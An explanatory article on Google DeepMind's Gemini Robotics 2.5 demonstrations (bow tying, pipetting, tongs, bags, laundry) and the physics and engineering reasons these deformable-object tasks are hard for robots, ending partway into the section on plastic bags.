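# Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the problem of soft objects: bow tying, pipettes, tongs, food and bags

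## What Google DeepMind showed in November 2026

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a neural network that controls robots. Google DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026 and showed robots using it to tie a ribbon into a bow on a gift box, move liquid with a pipette, serve food with tongs, open a bag and fold laundry. In the company's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) described it as DeepMind's most capable model of its type, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

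Most of these tasks involve a deformable object, which changes shape when handled. Examples include ribbon, cloth, plastic bags and soft food. Factory robots have for decades moved rigid parts, such as metal brackets, that keep their shape when gripped. A T-shirt, however, crumples and flops differently each time, as Park (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores*.

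DeepMind's robot demonstrations have featured soft objects from the start. When the company introduced the first Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it gave origami folding and packing a snack into a Ziploc bag as examples of difficult manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini Robotics 2 followed on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, although Constantin (2026) judged in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. DeepMind showed the ribbon bow a little over three months later.

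### From camera image to movement

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning it "converts vision and language input into motor control", according to Google DeepMind's product page for the model.

Suppose a person tells the robot to tie the ribbon. Cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints measure each joint's current angle. Software splits the images into small patches and the instruction into word fragments, then turns all of them into lists of numbers, which the network processes together. DeepMind built the Gemini Robotics family on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so the network does not have to learn from robot data alone which part of an image the word "ribbon" refers to.

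What comes out is another list of numbers, this time for the motors: typically the position each joint should reach in the next fraction of a second. VLAs commonly produce a short run of these commands at once. The motors carry them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the calculation starts again. Roboticists call the learned rule behind this loop a policy. If *o* stands for the images and joint angles at one moment and *l* for the instruction, the policy is a function π with

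π(*o*, *l*) = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ),

where each *a* is one complete set of motor commands and *k* is the length of the run.

The network doesn't have to work out how ribbon bends to operate in this loop. It may have learned some regularities about bending in training, or the loop may run fast enough to correct mistakes as they appear in the camera image. But fingers that hold a ribbon also tend to cover it, which makes mistakes harder to see and correct.

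A separate network, Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning"), handles longer jobs. It takes in the scene and the user's request, divides the job into steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the July version can also detect spills, slips and misalignments from live video during a task. So when a robot recovers from a dropped ribbon, either the VLA's quick loop or the slower network above it may be responsible, and a viewer can't tell which.

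### The robots and their hands

Engineers compare robot bodies by their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a joint or object can move. A rigid gift box has six, so six numbers describe its position and rotation exactly, three for each. Even a crude description of the ribbon on top, using thirty points along its length, takes ninety numbers.

A parallel gripper has two fingers that open and close like a clamp, giving it one degree of freedom. A multi-finger hand has several jointed fingers. The SharpaWave, the hand Parada named in July, has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom. Each command to it therefore takes roughly 22 numbers instead of one, not counting those for the arm.

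DeepMind showed its main July model on two machines, one with each kind of hand. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, had the SharpaWave hand. In one July example, a person asked it to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in place. Apptronik has not published Apollo 2's exact measurements, performance or price, according to *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), a report in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. Apollo 2's predecessor was 173 centimetres tall, weighed 73 kilograms, lifted 25 kilograms and ran for four hours on one battery.

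The Franka Duo (Park gives the fuller name, Franka F3 Duo) is a much plainer machine, with two arms for work at a table. DeepMind fitted it with parallel grippers, and in July it did jobs such as packing objects tightly together. Many academic laboratories use Franka arms, so outside researchers know this hardware far better than they know Apollo 2.

### The five demonstrations

Daws (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* that DeepMind said the release helps robots with everyday tools and with delicate, flexible objects. The tools are the pipette and the tongs. The ribbon, bag and laundry are flexible, and the pastry is delicate, though perhaps not flexible.

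The ribbon task ends with a bow on a gift box. How much of the work the robot did depends on the starting position, which is unconfirmed. If someone had already run the ribbon around the box and crossed the ends, the robot only had to form and tighten the loops. If the ribbon lay loose beside the box, the robot also had to do the wrapping.

It is also unconfirmed whether the robot used one hand or two. Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo both have two arms, so a second hand was available if either robot did the task. With two hands, one can hold a loop still while the other brings the second strand round. A single hand would have to do both with different fingers, which would be far more surprising.

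The SharpaWave is a reasonable guess for the hand used to tie the bow, but no source cited here confirms it. It tied knots in July, and two days after the November release Monitor still described Apollo 2 as having SharpaWave hands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the page on the new model, mentions hands with 22 degrees of freedom, the same number as the SharpaWave. But that page does not name the hand, and the model also runs grippers. Apollo does not always carry the same hands, either. The July results in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* include tests with hands from another maker, Inspire.

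**Pipetting.** A pipette is a laboratory tool that draws up a small measured volume of liquid and releases it elsewhere, usually when the user works a plunger with their thumb. At minimum, pipetting means moving liquid from one vessel to another. A laboratory worker also sets the volume and fits a clean disposable tip, but it is unconfirmed whether the robot did either. It is also unconfirmed which robot and which hand were used. A thumb would be a natural way to press the plunger, though a gripper could do it with a suitable holder.

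The robot used tongs to serve food, including pastries. It had to control both its grip on the tongs and how hard they squeezed the pastry. It is unconfirmed which robot did this and whether it picked up the tongs or started with them in its hand.

In the November 2026 release, one task was to open a bag. Bags also appeared in the two earlier releases, where a robot packed a snack into one in March 2025 and sealed one in July 2026. Opening a bag requires separating two thin layers, which is much easier if the bag starts slightly open than if it starts flat. Here too, the starting state, the robot and the hand are unconfirmed.

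**Folding laundry.** This was the least new of the five. In August, Park had already described robots folding laundry under Gemini Robotics 2, without saying whether Apollo 2 or the Franka Duo did it. The robot used in November is also unconfirmed. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) lists humanoids from LG and Weave Robotics that are already on sale and attempt laundry. The starting state matters for laundry too, because the robot skips the hardest step if the shirt is already laid flat.

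### Speed, cuts and human help

The value of a robot video as evidence also depends on its playback speed, whether it has been edited, and whether a person is controlling the robot. At four times real speed, a bow that takes two minutes to tie takes thirty seconds on screen. DeepMind's robots are not fast, and Parada acknowledged in July that their speed of movement still had to improve. An editor can also cut out a fumble or join the start of one attempt to the end of another.

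Teleoperation means controlling a robot from a distance. Engineers use it routinely, often to record training examples, and on video a teleoperated robot can look exactly like one that is running a policy. DeGeurin mentions a home robot called Neo, which attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it.

DeepMind's product page describes its models as solving complex tasks "autonomously", but this general claim is weaker evidence than a label on a particular clip. The playback speed, any cuts and any "autonomous" label are unconfirmed for the five November demonstrations. This is no reason to suspect a hidden operator. Without those details, the demonstrations support the conclusion that a robot running this model can reach these end states, but they give little evidence of how fast or how often it does so.

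DeepMind also described a factory trial alongside the release. Apollo 2 robots worked on running production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary, where they took metal brackets out of containers and laid them in trays in the order the line required. The ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Google reported a success rate of 96 per cent. Monitor noted that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help them. Google also published no comparison with human workers.

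Gobano Robotics, a French start-up much smaller than Google, has disclosed more about its robot's performance. According to DeGeurin, the company reported that its towel-folding robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with 99.5 per cent success, at 68 per cent of a human worker's throughput. Those figures cover only one machine and one kind of towel, but a laundry owner could base a decision on them. Google's single percentage is harder to use, and it concerns rigid metal brackets. The best-documented work of Gemini Robotics 2.5 outside the laboratory therefore provides almost no evidence of how well it handles ribbon.

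Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps, because DeepMind makes the model available only to its partners. The July VLA also went only to early-access partners, while developers could use the ER model through Google AI Studio, the company's public tool for building with its models. By August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page had a waitlist for people who wanted to test the robot models. Even a laboratory that has a pair of Franka arms still needs DeepMind's permission to test the model on bow tying.

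### Three explanations for the difficulty

DeepMind does not claim to have solved the problem of soft objects or of robot hands. In November Google cited unpredictable real-world conditions and the need for large amounts of physical data as obstacles in robotics, EconoTimes reported. In July the company had said that manipulation with many fingers remained challenging. Humanoid.guide's figures support this, as Apollo with SharpaWave hands tied a trash bag in only 44 per cent of attempts.

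There are three main views of what is holding robots back. The first is that they lack good models of soft materials, so they cannot predict what a ribbon or a bag will do when they pull on it. The second is that they have had too little training data, and that enough demonstrations and practice would produce the skill without explicit physics. The third is that their hands are too clumsy and their fingers feel too little of what they hold.

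## Why tying a ribbon bow is hard for a robot

Ribbon bends easily over its flat face but hardly at all along its edge. Knots hold by friction, which varies from one ribbon to the next. The robot's hands hide the knot from the camera as they tie it. A bow also takes several steps in a fixed order, so a small early mistake can spoil the later steps.

### Tying the bow, step by step

If the ribbon already runs under the box and up both sides, with its two ends loose on the lid, a two-handed robot can tie a bow in eight steps.

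The robot first has to pick up both ends of the ribbon. A ribbon a quarter of a millimetre thick lies almost flush with the box lid, so the fingers have to slide under an edge or pinch up a wrinkle. A camera above the box shows the ribbon's outline well, but not whether there is a gap beneath it. The fingers may miss the ribbon, or grip it so that it hangs at an awkward angle for the next movement.

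Next the robot lays the left end over the right. It has to keep the ribbon around the box taut while both hands are full and nothing holds the crossing in place. This step is the easiest to see because the crossing lies in the open between the hands, but the ribbon may still flip and show its dull side. Crossing right over left would also work at this step, but it changes which way the ribbon has to go four steps later.

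The left end, which now points right, has to go under the other strand and come up through the gap between them. The gap is only a few millimetres wide, too narrow for a hand, so the robot has to push the tip in, let go, and take hold again on the far side. While the tip is loose, the upper strand also hides it from the camera. If the tip folds over or snags, it can come back out where it went in, leaving two strands that cross without forming a knot.

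Pulling the ends apart tightens this half knot against the lid. The robot has to hold both ends and pull them about equally, or the knot slides towards one side of the box. The camera is little help in judging the pull, because a ribbon looks straight under both light and strong tension. The half knot also starts to loosen as soon as the hands relax. People wrapping presents often ask someone else to hold it down with a finger, but a robot working alone doesn't have that help.

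To form the first loop, one hand folds the right-hand end of the ribbon back on itself and pinches the two layers together at the base. The other hand keeps some tension on the other end so that the half knot doesn't slacken. The pinching fingers cover the spot where a camera would show whether they hold both layers. The loop shrinks or falls open if one layer slips, and it comes out twisted if the ribbon turns over during the fold.

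The free hand then wraps the other end around the base of the loop and the fingers holding it. Part of this path is behind the loop, where the camera can't see it. A person often wraps the ribbon over a thumb, then slides the thumb out to leave a hole for the next step. A thick gripper finger leaves a larger hole and may drag the ribbon along as it slides out. Wrapping in the wrong direction produces a weaker bow.

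To make the second loop, the robot now has to push a fold of the wrapped end through that hole. Ribbon buckles when pushed from behind, so a fingertip has to press the fold itself into the hole and another finger has to catch it on the far side. Meanwhile, the robot must keep hold of the first loop and stop the wrap from unwinding. The ribbon and fingers hide the inside of the hole from an outside camera. The bow has only one loop if the whole end goes through instead of a fold, and a fold that goes only halfway falls out at the next pull.

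Finally, each hand takes a loop and pulls outwards. Pulling one layer of each loop tightens the knot, but the other layer leads to the loose tail, so pulling that one lengthens the loop without tightening the knot. Unequal pulls leave one loop bigger than the other, and pulling a tail undoes the bow. A camera can show whether the loops are the same size, but it shows little about how tight the centre is.

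In half of these steps (the tuck, the first loop, the wrap and the second loop), fingers or other layers of ribbon cover the place that matters most. Roboticists call this occlusion, and it is a familiar problem with deformable linear objects, which are long, thin and flexible, like rope and cable. *Active Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Perception of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026), which deals mainly with cables and wires, calls perception under occlusion and in cluttered industrial scenes "a central bottleneck" despite rapid progress. Engineers have tried adding camera views, using earlier frames to infer where a hidden stretch has gone, and moving the camera while the robot handles the object. *UniStateDLO* (2025) proposes a method for estimating and tracking the shape of these objects when part of them is hidden.

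Ribbon also has a problem that round cable doesn't: it can almost vanish from the camera image when it turns edge on. A typical gift ribbon is 25 millimetres wide but only a quarter of a millimetre thick.

### A reef knot with loops

A bow has the same basic structure as a reef knot, also called a square knot. MIT's *Untangling the Mechanics of Knots* describes tying a reef knot by crossing the left end of rope over the right and bringing it under and out, then doing it again starting with right over left. Each pass makes a half knot, and the two half knots twist in opposite directions. A bow uses folded loops instead of loose ends for the second half knot. Knot experts call this a slipped reef knot, because pulling a tail slips the fold out again.

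If both half knots twist the same way, the result is a granny knot, or a granny bow if the knot has loops. A single reversed crossing is enough to cause this. In the method above, it happens if the robot wraps the ribbon round the loop in the wrong direction for the way it first crossed the ends.

A granny bow is weaker than a reef bow. Daily-Diamond, Gregg and O'Reilly (2017) studied the difference with shoelaces in *The roles of impact and inertia*. They first filmed a runner on a treadmill at 900 frames per second. Her granny bow changed little for many strides, then came undone within one or two. When she ran with reef bows tied about as tightly, neither came undone during the test.

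The three engineers then built a pendulum to test knots without a runner. It swung a knotted lace into a surface and stopped it with a jolt of about seven times the acceleration of gravity, similar to the jolts they had measured on a walker's shoes. They used identical laces two millimetres thick, set the loops and tails to equal lengths with a template, and tightened every knot by hanging weights from its loops. Some laces also carried small weights on their tails, which made the tails pull harder as they whipped. Each test lasted up to 15 minutes.

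With three-gram weights on the tails, the reef bow came undone in 8 of 15 tests. The granny bow, mounted either of two ways, came undone in every test. With lighter weights and the same direction of impact, no reef bow failed completely. But when the blow came from the side, 40 per cent of reef bows failed with only two grams on each tail.

Daily-Diamond and colleagues explained the sudden failures as a runaway process. Each impact loosens the centre of the knot, which reduces friction, and the swinging tail then pulls a little ribbon or lace out of the loop. This makes the tail longer and heavier and the loop smaller, so the next swing pulls out more. They suspected that the granny bow fails sooner because its centre has to twist as it tightens, whereas a reef bow can lie flat, but they couldn't prove it.

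A gift box on a shelf isn't jolted by thousands of footsteps as a shoe is, so even a granny bow may last until someone opens the present. The experiment still matters for judging a robot, because a bow with two neat loops can be a granny bow, the weaker kind. The loops of a reef bow tend to lie in line with the incoming ribbon, while those of a granny bow tend to turn across it. No source cited here reports which kind Gemini Robotics 2.5 tied in November.

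The robot may also have to know how the knot began. If it always starts left over right, it can always wrap in the same direction. If a person has already crossed the ends, the robot has to work out which end went over, and the first loop and its own fingers may hide the crossing when it wraps. A policy that acts only on the current camera image has no record of images from ten seconds earlier.

### How ribbon bends and twists

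Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a ribbon takes far more because it can bend and twist. A ribbon modeled as fifty short, stiff segments joined end to end needs three angles per segment, one for the bend over the flat face, one for the bend along the edge and one for the twist. That makes 150 numbers, plus three to locate one end.

Two hands directly control only 12 of the 153 numbers that describe the ribbon, because each firm grip sets the ribbon's position and rotation at one point, which takes six numbers. The other 141 depend on the ribbon's weight and stiffness, friction, and contact with the box and the fingers. Moving a hand by a centimetre can therefore change the shape of the whole ribbon between the hands, and the change depends on the ribbon's previous shape.

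Those shapes are not equally likely, because ribbon bends far more easily in some directions than in others. The bending stiffness of a uniform strip is proportional to the cube of its depth in the direction of the bend, and to its other dimension. The strip is therefore stiffer along its edge than over its face by a factor of (width ÷ thickness)². For a ribbon 25 millimetres wide and 0.25 millimetres thick, that is 100², or 10,000. The ratio for a woven ribbon will differ because its threads can slide past each other, but the effect is still noticeable when you try to lay gift ribbon in a flat curve on a table.

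Bending and twisting a ribbon both store energy in it, and a ribbon left to itself settles into a shape where that stored energy, together with its weight, is as low as its surroundings allow. The standard theory of thin rods, named after the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff, gives the stored energy as

*E* = ½ ∫ (*B*₁κ₁² + *B*₂κ₂² + *C*ω²) d*s*.

Here κ₁ is how sharply the ribbon bends over its flat face, κ₂ is how sharply it bends along its edge, and ω is the twist per unit length. *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C* are the corresponding stiffnesses, and the integral adds up the energy along the length *s*. If *B*₂ is 10,000 times *B*₁, the energy that rolls a stretch of ribbon into a curve of one-centimetre radius would bend the same stretch edgewise only into a curve of one-metre radius. So when a robot moves a ribbon's end sideways, the ribbon usually twists or folds instead of lying flat in a curve, as a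 cord would.

Kirchhoff's formula works well for round cords and less well for ribbon. If someone twists a flat strip while keeping its centreline straight, its edges form spirals, which are longer than the centreline. For a 25-millimetre ribbon with one full twist in ten centimetres, each edge would have to stretch by about 27 per cent. Ribbon hardly stretches, so it curls or buckles instead. Bending and twisting are therefore linked in ribbon, and the formula's three separate terms leave out that link.

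*Roadmap to the morphological instabilities of a stretched twisted ribbon* (2014) traces the problem to the assumptions that the cross-section keeps its shape and that the stiffnesses stay constant however much the strip twists. A rival theory, named after Michael Sadowsky, treats narrow ribbon as a surface that can't stretch. According to *Discrete Elastic Ribbons* (2026), this adds an energy term that grows with the fourth power of the twist divided by the square of the bend. The energy therefore becomes infinite if the ribbon twists without bending, which is physically too strict and causes difficulties in computer calculations.

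Theorists have brought the two approaches closer together. In *Wunderlich, meet Kirchhoff*, Dias and Audoly (2014) adapted the equations for thin rods to unstretchable ribbon, so that one framework covers both. Audoly and Neukirch later worked out a formula that matches Kirchhoff's at small strains and Sadowsky's at large ones, according to *Discrete Elastic Ribbons*. *Simple deformation measures for Discrete elastic rods and ribbons* (2021) notes that this formula is less accurate near the sharp, cone-like points that often form in ribbons.

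*A ruled narrow elastic strip model with corrected energy* (2025) describes the question of which strip models most reliably match experiments as "still very much an open area of research", even for something as basic as how many times a strip changes its direction of curvature. These models mostly describe clean elastic strips, without woven threads, old creases or contact with fingers. People tie bows without solving any of these equations, and one of the main disagreements among the three views is whether a robot needs better models, either for planning or for practice in simulation.

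### What holds the knot

A ribbon wrapped round a post shows why friction is so powerful. If someone holds one end with tension *T*₁, the other end can resist a pull of up to *T*₂ before the ribbon slips, where

*T*₂ / *T*₁ = *e*^(μθ).

This is the capstan relation, where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of wrap in radians. With μ = 0.3 and one full turn, the ratio is about 6.6, so a pull of 1 newton can hold back a pull of 6.6 newtons.

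Because the relation is exponential, small differences in material have a large effect. One turn gives a ratio of 3.5 at a friction coefficient of 0.2 and 12.3 at 0.4, so a pull that suits a rough ribbon may be wrong for smooth satin.

The relation also helps explain why the first half knot loosens when the robot lets go. Friction multiplies the tension on the held end, so when that tension drops to zero, there is nothing to multiply. The second half knot prevents this by pressing on the first and trapping its ends. But friction also makes the knot harder to tighten. If the robot pulls one side with 6.6 newtons, as little as one newton may reach the far side of a full turn, and the knot can stay slack inside even when the ribbon outside looks taut.

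The capstan relation ignores the material's stiffness. In *Untangling the mechanics and topology in the frictional response*, Jawed, Dieleman and colleagues (2015) tested when stiffness matters. They tied overhand knots in springy nickel-titanium rods about a quarter of a millimetre thick, passing the end through the loop between one and ten times. A machine then slowly pulled each knot tighter and recorded the force.

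Tightening the simplest knot took about four times the force that the loop's springiness alone would produce. Knots with three or more passes took at least about forty times that force, because the strands wound round each other over a longer stretch and rubbed along all of it. The formulas for these longer knots also imply that halving the loop's radius multiplies the required force by about 2.8, so a hand that keeps pulling with the same force would stall before the knot was tight.

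Daily-Diamond and colleagues, by contrast, could barely measure the bending stiffness of their shoelaces and judged it negligible compared with friction. Ribbon probably falls between the two cases. It bends across its flat face almost as easily as a lace, but it resists and creases where the knot forces it to turn on edge. Neither experiment used ribbon, so this is an inference from its shape.

How well a knot holds depends on its material as well as its pattern. *Biomechanics of surgical knot security*, a review of laboratory tests on stitches, attributes a knot's grip to friction where the strands press together. The grip depends on the roughness of the surface, the area of contact, how easily the material deforms and, most of all, the path the strands take through the knot.

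*Topological mechanics of knots and tangles* (Patil, Sandt and colleagues, 2020) explains why a reef knot holds better than a granny knot made from the same material, which the shoelace study had not done. When someone pulls a knot tight, the two strands at each crossing slide past each other, and friction makes each one twist the other either clockwise or anticlockwise. Twists in the same direction let the strands roll over each other, so the knot works loose, while twists in opposite directions block the rolling and lock the knot.

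They turned this into a number by scoring each crossing +1 or −1 for the direction of its twist and calculating the variance of the scores. A reef knot has six crossings, three of each sign, which gives a variance of 1, the highest possible. In a granny knot all six have the same sign, so the variance is 0. They also measured how much neighbouring strands slide in opposite directions, because two knots with the same variance can differ in strength depending on which ends carry the load.

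To check the theory, Patil and colleagues tied knots in fibres that change colour under strain, and the colours matched their computer simulations. They also tied pairs of thin, slippery polyethylene fibres together and hung heavier and heavier weights from them, jiggling the line, until the knots pulled through. The reef knot held more weight than the granny, as predicted, over 16 tests of the reef and 12 of the granny.

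The tests used plain knots joining two round fibres, not bows in flat ribbon, but the loading is similar. In both the tests and a ribbon tied round a box, each strand has one end under tension and one end free. The researchers said a good model of more complicated knots would also need to include the friction of the particular material and the details of how the strands touch.

MIT's *How strong is your knot?* quotes Jörn Dunkel, who led the work, as saying the model should let someone look at "two knots that are almost identical" and pick the better one. To do that, the person has to see which strand is on top at every crossing. Six crossings allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations of over and under, which can all have the same outline, so a robot that sees only the outline can't tell a reef knot from a granny knot.

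### Errors over eight steps

Suppose each of the eight steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and the robot repairs none of them, it completes the bow with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to about 92 per cent. To tie 99 bows out of 100, the robot would need to succeed at each step almost 99.9 per cent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a robot can be fairly good at every step of a task and still fail at the whole task more than half the time. Apollo tied a trash bag in 44 per cent of attempts in July. If that task also consisted of eight equally difficult steps, Apollo would have succeeded at each one about 90 per cent of the time.

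Failures in a real attempt are not fully independent, so multiplying the success rates of the individual steps can misestimate the overall rate. If engineers measure each step from a neat starting position, the product will probably be too high, because in practice the wrap starts from whatever loop the previous step left. That loop may count as a success but still be a little too small or too twisted for the next movement. The product can also be too low if failures cluster. For example, a slippery ribbon may cause several failures in the same attempt, which spoil one bow instead of several.

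Retries raise the success rate much more. If the robot notices every failed step, puts the ribbon back where it was and retries once, the success rate for each step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the whole bow succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. If it can do this for only half of its failures, the whole bow succeeds about 81 per cent of the time. Untying everything and starting again once gives about 89 per cent, but takes much more time.

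Some mistakes are easy to correct. If the robot drops an end of the ribbon, it can see the end and pick it up again. A fold that has missed the hole is harder to notice, and pulling on it may tighten the ribbon into a tangle that the robot has to undo. A reversed wrap is worse, because it produces a granny bow even though every later step can go smoothly and leave two even loops. Unless the robot can recognise a granny bow, it will count the attempt as a success and stop.

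## What pipettes, tongs, food and plastic bags demand

A robot can pipette smoothly and still transfer the wrong amount, just as it can tie a neat bow that turns out to be a granny knot. A tube that should hold 1,000 microlitres (one millilitre) looks almost the same with 950. A pipette is rigid and its narrow tip keeps the liquid in shape, so six numbers for the pipette's position and orientation and one for its plunger describe nearly everything the robot has to control. The difficulty therefore has little to do with soft material.

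Tongs are almost as simple as pipettes, although the pastry they hold can break. Of these objects, the plastic bag is the most like ribbon, because it can take many shapes and its folds hide parts of it.

### Pipetting an exact volume

The usual laboratory pipette works by moving air. A plunger on top drives a piston inside the handle and has two stops. Pressing the plunger to the first stop pushes out a volume of air equal to the volume of liquid the user has set. Pressing harder, to the second stop, pushes out a little extra air to clear the last drop.

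To draw up liquid, the robot presses the plunger to the first stop while the tip is in the air. It then dips the tip just below the surface and lets the plunger rise slowly, which creates a partial vacuum that pulls liquid into the tip. To dispense the liquid into the other vessel, it presses the plunger to the first stop, then to the second, and lifts the tip clear before releasing the plunger. If it releases the plunger too early, the pipette sucks some of the liquid back.

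It is easy to press to the second stop by mistake before drawing up the liquid, which makes the pipette take in too much. Laboratory workers sometimes do this deliberately with thick or foaming liquids and leave the surplus in the tip. A person can feel the first stop because the resistance under the thumb suddenly increases. A robot has to measure that force or know exactly how far it has pushed the plunger.

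The tip's position also affects the volume drawn. *Revisiting the Micropipetting Techniques in Biomedical Sciences* recommends holding the pipette nearly vertical while drawing liquid. A tip too close to the surface can take in air, and one too deep can take in too much liquid. Releasing the plunger quickly can splash the liquid and contaminate the pipette's shaft. To dispense, the user touches the tip to the vessel wall at 45 degrees and slides it upwards, so that no liquid clings to the opening.

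Angle and depth matter because the air trapped in the pipette can expand. *Open Design 3D-Printable Adjustable Micropipette that Meets the ISO Standard for Accuracy* describes a home-made pipette whose first version drew up too little water, because the weight of the water in the tip expanded the air above it. A column of water five centimetres high lowers the air pressure by about half a per cent. Two millilitres of air above that column would expand by about 10 microlitres, and that much less water would enter the tip. A corrected scale can allow for this, but only at one angle. Tilting the same pipette by 45 degrees lowers the column to 3.5 centimetres and lets in about 3 microlitres more.

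Those few microlitres matter under ISO 8655, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for pipettes. ISO (2002) allowed a 1,000-microlitre pipette a systematic error of 8 microlitres and a random error of 3. The systematic error is the difference between the average of ten deliveries and the selected volume, and the random error is how much the deliveries vary. The limits were 0.12 and 0.08 microlitres for a 10-microlitre pipette, and both were 5 per cent of the volume for a 1-microlitre pipette.

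ISO replaced that edition in 2022 with one that sets error limits at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of a pipette's volume, according to Mettler Toledo's *Maximum Permissible Errors*. The lower settings matter because an error of 8 microlitres is 0.8 per cent of 1,000 microlitres but 8 per cent of 100. Gilson's *Updated ISO 8655 Guidelines for Pipette Calibration and Testing* gives a systematic error limit of 3 microlitres for the company's own 1,000-microlitre model when it dispenses 100.

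An ordinary video could not show whether a robot meets these limits. Eight microlitres of water form a drop about 2.5 millimetres across, and in a tube one centimetre wide they change the water level by a tenth of a millimetre. To check the volume, a laboratory would weigh the water from ten deliveries, looking for differences of a few milligrams. DeepMind's pipetting demonstration is therefore evidence that the robot can move liquid between vessels, but it provides almost no information about accuracy.

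People find accurate pipetting hard too. *Design and Validation of a Pressure-Driven Liquid Metering System* cites a test of ten novices in which many measurements fell outside the tolerances, most often with 20 microlitres of water or less. It also cites a digital pipette on a robot arm with errors of about 0.5 per cent or lower. The pipette measures the liquid and the arm only has to position the tip, which is much easier than working a plunger with a robotic thumb.

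Fixed liquid-handling machines have pipetted for years, carrying the tip along rails to known positions and using a motor to move the piston a set distance. Some also check for faults. *A Study on Micropipetting Detection Technology of Automatic Enzyme Immunoassay Analyzer* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that monitors the air pressure during each transfer and photographs the tip if the pressure suggests a fault. Very small volumes remain difficult even for machines. The automated pump in *Low Cost Three-Dimensional Programmed Mini-Pump Used in PCR* had an error of 0.2 per cent at 10 microlitres but 5.6 per cent at one microlitre, partly because surface tension holds back some of the water.

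A general-purpose robot is unlikely to beat these machines at the transfer itself. Its advantage would be in the work around the transfer, such as uncapping tubes, carrying samples between instruments and using a bench laid out for people. That could suit a laboratory whose experiments change every week. But fixed machines are getting cheaper, and some laboratories have built them from hobbyist 3D printers, so the robot would have to be flexible enough to justify a much higher price.

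### Holding a pastry with tongs

Picking up a pastry with tongs means controlling a contact that the robot's fingers don't touch. Typical serving tongs have a hinge at one end and tips at the other, and the hand squeezes somewhere in between. If *a* is the distance from the hinge to the fingers and *L* is the distance from the hinge to the tips, then each finger has to push with a force of roughly

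*F* = *S* + (*L*/*a*)*N*,

where *N* is the force of each tip on the pastry and *S* is the force needed to hold the empty tongs at the same width against their spring.

If the fingers press the tongs 10 centimetres from the hinge and the tips are 25 centimetres from it, applying each newton to the pastry takes 2.5 newtons at the fingers, plus the force needed to compress the spring. A finger that closes one millimetre too far moves the tip on its side of the tongs 2.5 millimetres too far, which may be enough to crack a thin crust.

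The pastry falls if the friction at the two tips can't support its weight. To lift a pastry of mass *m* with an upward acceleration *A*, each tip has to press with at least

*N* = *m*(*g* + *A*) / 2μ,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 60-gram pastry and a coefficient of 0.4, that is about 0.7 newtons when the pastry is still and 1.1 newtons if the arm jerks it upwards at five metres per second squared. If the crust breaks at 2 newtons, the robot has to stay between 1.1 and 2. A greasy pastry with half the friction would need 2.2 newtons during the same jerk, so the robot would have to move more slowly or put the tips underneath.

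Force sensors in the fingers don't measure *N* directly. If the spring force is 5 newtons, closing the tongs empty takes 5 newtons and holding the pastry still takes about 6.8, so most of the force the sensors measure comes from the spring. They can detect the pastry starting to slide only through small changes in force or vibrations in the metal. The camera has a clearer view of the food than of ribbon, because the hand is well away from the food. It can show a pastry slipping but may not show that a crust is about to crack.

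The robot also has to stop the tongs from turning in its hand, since the food hangs well beyond its fingers. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of challenges for humanoid robots, Benjie Holson wrote that people use a "strong tool grasp" for all sorts of activities but that it is very challenging for robot grippers. Tongs are fairly easy to use in one respect, because they only open and close, as a parallel gripper does. A simple gripper might therefore manage the task if it started with the tongs firmly in place. Picking them up from a table and turning them round would be much harder.

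### Why food is hard to repeat

Two croissants from the same tray differ in width and curve, and one from the edge may have a harder crust. Their stiffness also changes as they cool or absorb moisture. A glazed bun may stick to one tip when the tongs open to release it. A robot can't restore a crushed pastry, though it can often untie a failed bow and start again.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried tasks from Holson's list. Its robot made a peanut butter sandwich, using a knife to scoop and spread the peanut butter. Holson had ranked using a key as harder, but the company considered the sandwich harder because spreading took delicate force. The robot has to apply that force through a tool, as it does with tongs.

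The robot also peeled an orange, but it needed a tool because its gripper couldn't do the job. Using the tool broke the rules, so Physical Intelligence didn't count the result as a success. The robot had to keep track of which parts it had already peeled and balance its forces to avoid damaging the fruit. The company reported an average success rate of 52 per cent and average progress of 72 per cent across all the tasks the robot attempted. Those averages include jobs such as opening a door and turning a sock inside out, so they give only a rough idea of how well the robot handled food.

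### Separating the layers of a bag

A new plastic bag lies flat with its two sides pressed together, and static electricity can make them cling. The film may also be transparent or shiny, which makes depth cameras less reliable, and a fold can hide the mouth. To open the bag, a robot has to grip one layer without the other, pull the mouth wide, and keep it open while something goes in.

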